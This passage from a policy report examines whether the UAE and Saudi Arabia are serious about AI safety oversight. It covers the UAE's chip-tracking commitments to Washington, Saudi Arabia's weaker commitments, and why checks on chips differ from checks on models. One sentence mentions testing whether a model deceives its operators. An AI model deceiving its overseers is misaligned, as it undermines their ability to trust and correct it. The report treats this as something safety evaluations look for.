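| Signed the declaration | 95% | 85% | 32% |
| Absent from the Network at its founding | 80% | 95% | 27% |
| Both | 76% | 81% | 29% |
| No public testing body two years later | 50% | 90% | 19% |
| Let an independent body test a state-owned company's model and publish the results | 40% | 5% | 77% |

In the third row, we assume that signing and joining are independent once we know whether a government is serious. They probably aren't quite, since a diplomatically well-connected country is more likely to be invited to do both, but allowing for this would probably make little difference.

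Seeing both the signature and the absence would also barely change other starting estimates. Someone who began at 60% would end at about 59%, and someone who began at 10% would end at about 9%.

The 80% estimate for absence is easier to dispute, but comparable countries give some reason to prefer it. Only one of the 15, Kenya, joined the Network, and under the 80% estimate we would expect between one and two to have done so. A critic might think that half of all serious governments would have joined. Absence alone would then lower the chance further, to 18%, but we would also expect about three of the 15 to have joined. Fifteen countries are too few to settle the matter.

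The last two rows matter more. A government can create a testing body without anyone else's permission, so failing to do so for two years is better evidence of its priorities than being left out of an international group. Opening a state-owned company to independent testing would be much stronger evidence still, because a government that did not care about oversight would have little reason to risk it. Neither state is known to have done this. However, under these numbers, about one in five governments with no testing body after two years would be serious but slow.

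### India and Singapore

India was one of the 14 outsiders, and it announced a safety institute about ten weeks after the Network first met. Kore and Dhawan also include Israel, another of the 14, in a second wave of countries where institutes were emerging in 2025. At least two of the 14 therefore moved towards an institute soon after the Network began, so absence from the founding group did not rule out starting one.

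The UAE compares somewhat unfavourably with India. Both countries endorsed the same Seoul text and agreed to host a summit. The UAE has much more money per person, yet by December 2026 it had announced no equivalent of India's institute. However, India has far more engineers, and its institute has yet to become a major source of published evaluations, so the practical difference between the two countries may be smaller than it appears.

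A small population is not an obstacle. Singapore has fewer people than the UAE, but it helped found the Network, and it did so without first building a large new agency. Kore and Dhawan describe its Digital Trust Centre as a body with a different name that does similar work.

Singapore's membership was almost as predictable as the UAE's absence, because Singapore had endorsed the Statement of Intent and most endorsers joined. Singapore also led much of the Network's later joint testing, which is better evidence of its intent. That work took skilled staff time and produced results other countries could use. A government that wanted only the title of founding member could have contributed much less, as some members have.

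### What the UAE offered for American chips

The UAE has accepted demanding and intrusive conditions in a related area, export controls on advanced computer chips. The United States restricts exports of these chips to keep them from reaching China or other rivals, either directly or through a third country (known as diversion). The UAE wanted the chips badly and offered a lot in return.

In April 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1.5 billion partnership. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, it came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement that sets binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. The embassy puts the UAE's total investment commitment to its partnership with the United States at $1.4 trillion. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that Washington first approved chips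 for American companies operating in the UAE after the Emiratis had promised reciprocal investments. G42's own licences were still held up then.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, estimates that one gigawatt of computing needs roughly 500,000 chips, about 14 times as many. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus alone is meant to reach one gigawatt, so the UAE needed to stay on good terms with the officials who would decide on later shipments.

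On 14 January 2026 the UAE joined the Pax Silica supply-chain group. Saeed Al Hajeri, the minister who signed for the UAE, said membership brought access to technology, "seats on the table" and faster approval of Emirati investments in the United States, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals* (2026).

G42 made its most unusual offer about six weeks later, on 23 February, when it announced plans to build a system called the Common Operating Picture, which would give continuous information about the American chips in its data centres. G42 plans to verify where each chip is, who physically controls it and whether its users have permission. It also wants to track use of the chips cryptographically, down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. A manager who moved chips to an unapproved site or rented them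 to a banned customer should then be easier to catch than under occasional audits.

This was a company's proposal, although the chips would run in a secure environment that G42 developed with guidance from both governments. The Emirati embassy later said G42 was already piloting the system. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, called it voluntary. The UAE also promoted it as a model for other Pax Silica members, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

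The United States rewarded the UAE quickly. In July 2026 it moved the country into A:5, a group of trusted export destinations, making it the first Arab country with this status, Ata (2026) reports in *Major US boost for UAE*. Emirati government agencies can now get advanced chips without a licence, as can G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies for their Emirati sites. American officials justified the change by citing the military partnership and the UAE's promise to prevent diversion and misuse, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*.

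The approval for G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days. By 6 April 2027 they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval again, and the rule doesn't specify what becoming one involves. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring the companies, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026).

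The short approval works like what Fearon calls tying hands, except that the punishment for breaking promises would come from Washington rather than a domestic audience. If G42 broke its promises, it could lose the chips its whole plan depends on. The UAE also drew criticism in Beijing by signing the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, in which ten Pax Silica participants promised to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain.

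This record is good evidence that the UAE can accept foreign scrutiny of its most important AI company. It weakens any argument that model testing would intrude too much on Emirati sovereignty, since giving a foreign government real-time information about who uses a data centre is already very intrusive. But the UAE received American chips in exchange, and nobody has offered it anything comparable for testing models. The record therefore doesn't show that the UAE would accept similar scrutiny for safety without a reward.

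### Saudi Arabia's position on chips

Saudi Arabia has made fewer public promises. Humain and G42 both received approval in November 2025, on the condition that they meet what the Commerce Department called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Soliman urged the department to publish these requirements. Humain may have accepted strict conditions in private, but there is no public Saudi counterpart to G42's plan for tracking chips.

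Saudi Arabia was also outside Pax Silica for at least the first half of 2026. Helberg said in January that talks with Riyadh were in their "early stages". The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), published in June, lists Qatar and the UAE as members but not Saudi Arabia. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) does not list Saudi Arabia among the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration in November, but this is weak evidence about membership because many members did not sign.

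One possible explanation is that the kingdom started building later and has needed fewer chips so far, so it has had less reason to make a large offer. It may also want to keep more room for Chinese partners, or the negotiations may be slow. It clearly depends on Washington, since The National notes that both Gulf countries need American export approvals.

Saudi officials mostly present the country as a good place to do business. In Silicon Valley, the communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, offered AI companies computing capacity, capital and customers, and said the kingdom was working with private companies on more than 14 gigawatts of capacity. Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) reports that he cited the deployment of Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, as an example for others to follow. A minister trying to attract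 foreign developers may hesitate to demand test results from them, though he could also present a respected testing body as a reason to trust the country.

### Why checks on chips are not checks on models

An organisation can pass a check on its chips and fail a check on its model, or the reverse. The chip check covers where the hardware is, who controls it, and who is using it, while the model check covers behaviour, such as whether the model can help an untrained person make a virus or whether it deceives its operators.

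Suppose an approved American company trains a new model in Abu Dhabi, with every chip in the right building, every engineer cleared, and no Chinese company involved. G42's tracking would show nothing wrong, but the model might still be able to plan a devastating cyberattack, and nobody would know until someone tested it. Now suppose a smuggler sells the chips to a banned company that uses them for a harmless shopping assistant. The tracking system should detect the smuggling, but a safety evaluation of the assistant would find nothing to worry about.

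American policy has the same limit. In November 2026 the US government restricted the sale of large amounts of remote computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that such companies could train models that help develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials were plainly worried about what models can do, but they controlled who gets the computing power. The same rule removed an earlier control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), although the government had never enforced the package of rules that included it.

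Singapore belongs to both the Network and Pax Silica. Four days after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the United States began requiring licences for many chip exports to it, naming it among five countries with a higher than normal risk of diversion. The UAE is outside the Network, yet its approved companies can buy chips without a licence. Washington evidently does not treat skill in testing models as proof that a country can keep chips from China, and the reverse inference would be equally wrong.

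The declaration does not commit its signatories to testing models. It describes theft, disruption and hostile control of technology. The signatories plan a working group on the security and resilience of "super intelligence", which is the US government's current name for AI in general, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. Helberg has urged governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", so Pax Silica is unlikely to press the UAE for stricter rules on models.

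Some of the equipment and skills used for export compliance could also serve safety oversight. A regulator could use records of computing use to spot an unusually large training job, then ask for safety tests before release. The access controls that protect chips can also help protect a model's weights from theft. For this to become safety oversight, the UAE would have to give the information to a public body with the power and expertise to examine the model. G42 instead plans to use the information to show that it complies with export controls.

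### Four explanations of the motives

Published analysis of the Gulf states' AI policy deals mainly with chips, investment and US-China rivalry. Analysts say less about why the two governments take part in safety diplomacy, so some of the explanations below come from officials or from people writing about a single institution. The explanations are compatible with one another, and different parts of the same government may have different motives.

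Prestige is the simplest explanation. Middle East AI News offered it for ICAIRE when it called the centre a soft power play, and it would also account for Saudi Arabia's pride in being the first Arab member of GPAI. In the Saudi case, it fits the Paris summit worst, because signing there would have been easy and visible, yet the kingdom's name is missing from the published lists. The UAE did sign in Paris, but its state news agency barely boasted about it. Prestige also fails to explain why G42 took on the dull and intrusive work of tracking chips, which few foreigners will hear about.

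Some accounts emphasise a balance between Washington and Beijing. The title of a Semafor article by Matthew Martin (2026), *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, likens Saudi Arabia to a neutral country. The kingdom buys American chips while working with China on AI training, and it had not joined Pax Silica by June 2026. However, Humain's expansion relies heavily on American chips, which it can buy only with Washington's approval, and this dependence fits poorly with a desire for neutrality.

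Hedging between the United States and China is a poor explanation of the UAE's behavior. The UAE gave up its AI ties with China for access to chips, and its ambassador has explicitly denied hedging. It also joined Pax Silica, which Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration’s Pax Silica agreement* (2026) describes as part of an American effort to stop allies from working with rivals such as China. Soliman, who studies the region at the Middle East Institute in Washington, has a more convincing account. He told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf gains autonomy over time by building itself into America's computing network. A country that becomes hard to replace can later ask for more. But this account doesn't explain why the UAE is outside the Network, since joining a group that the United States helped to found would also have suited a pro-American strategy.

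Another possibility is that the two governments want to test models but have not yet had time to build the teams. No prominent analyst seems to have argued this for both states, though the Dubai policy brief that made the case for an Emirati safety institute comes closest. The explanation fits Saudi Arabia better, because Humain dates only from 2025. Even so, SDAIA has had the staff to submit dozens of policies to the OECD and could have published one small test in Arabic. The explanation fits the UAE less well, mainly because G42 already assesses models for dangerous abilities. The country has some of the necessary people, but the government has not publicly asked them to work for an independent body.

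Officials tend to give a more flattering explanation, that their governments are sincere but think first about ethics and AI's effects on society. Jawaher Al-Oufaisan of ICAIRE makes this case for Saudi Arabia, and Omar Al Olama's preference for governing outcomes suggests something similar for the UAE. This would explain why Saudi Arabia has spent more on UNESCO's principles than on evaluations. The imprisonment of people who criticise the government online fits this explanation worst, because UNESCO's principles begin with human rights. Some Saudi officials may still sincerely care about biased hospital software but have no say over the courts.

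The UAE's most detailed safety document, G42's framework, is about biological weapons and cyberattacks and has little to do with ethics in this sense. The man who controls G42 is also the national security adviser, so at least one powerful part of the Emirati state knows what severe risks from AI look like and has paid people to think about them. It is much less clear whether that part of the state wants a public body to check their work.
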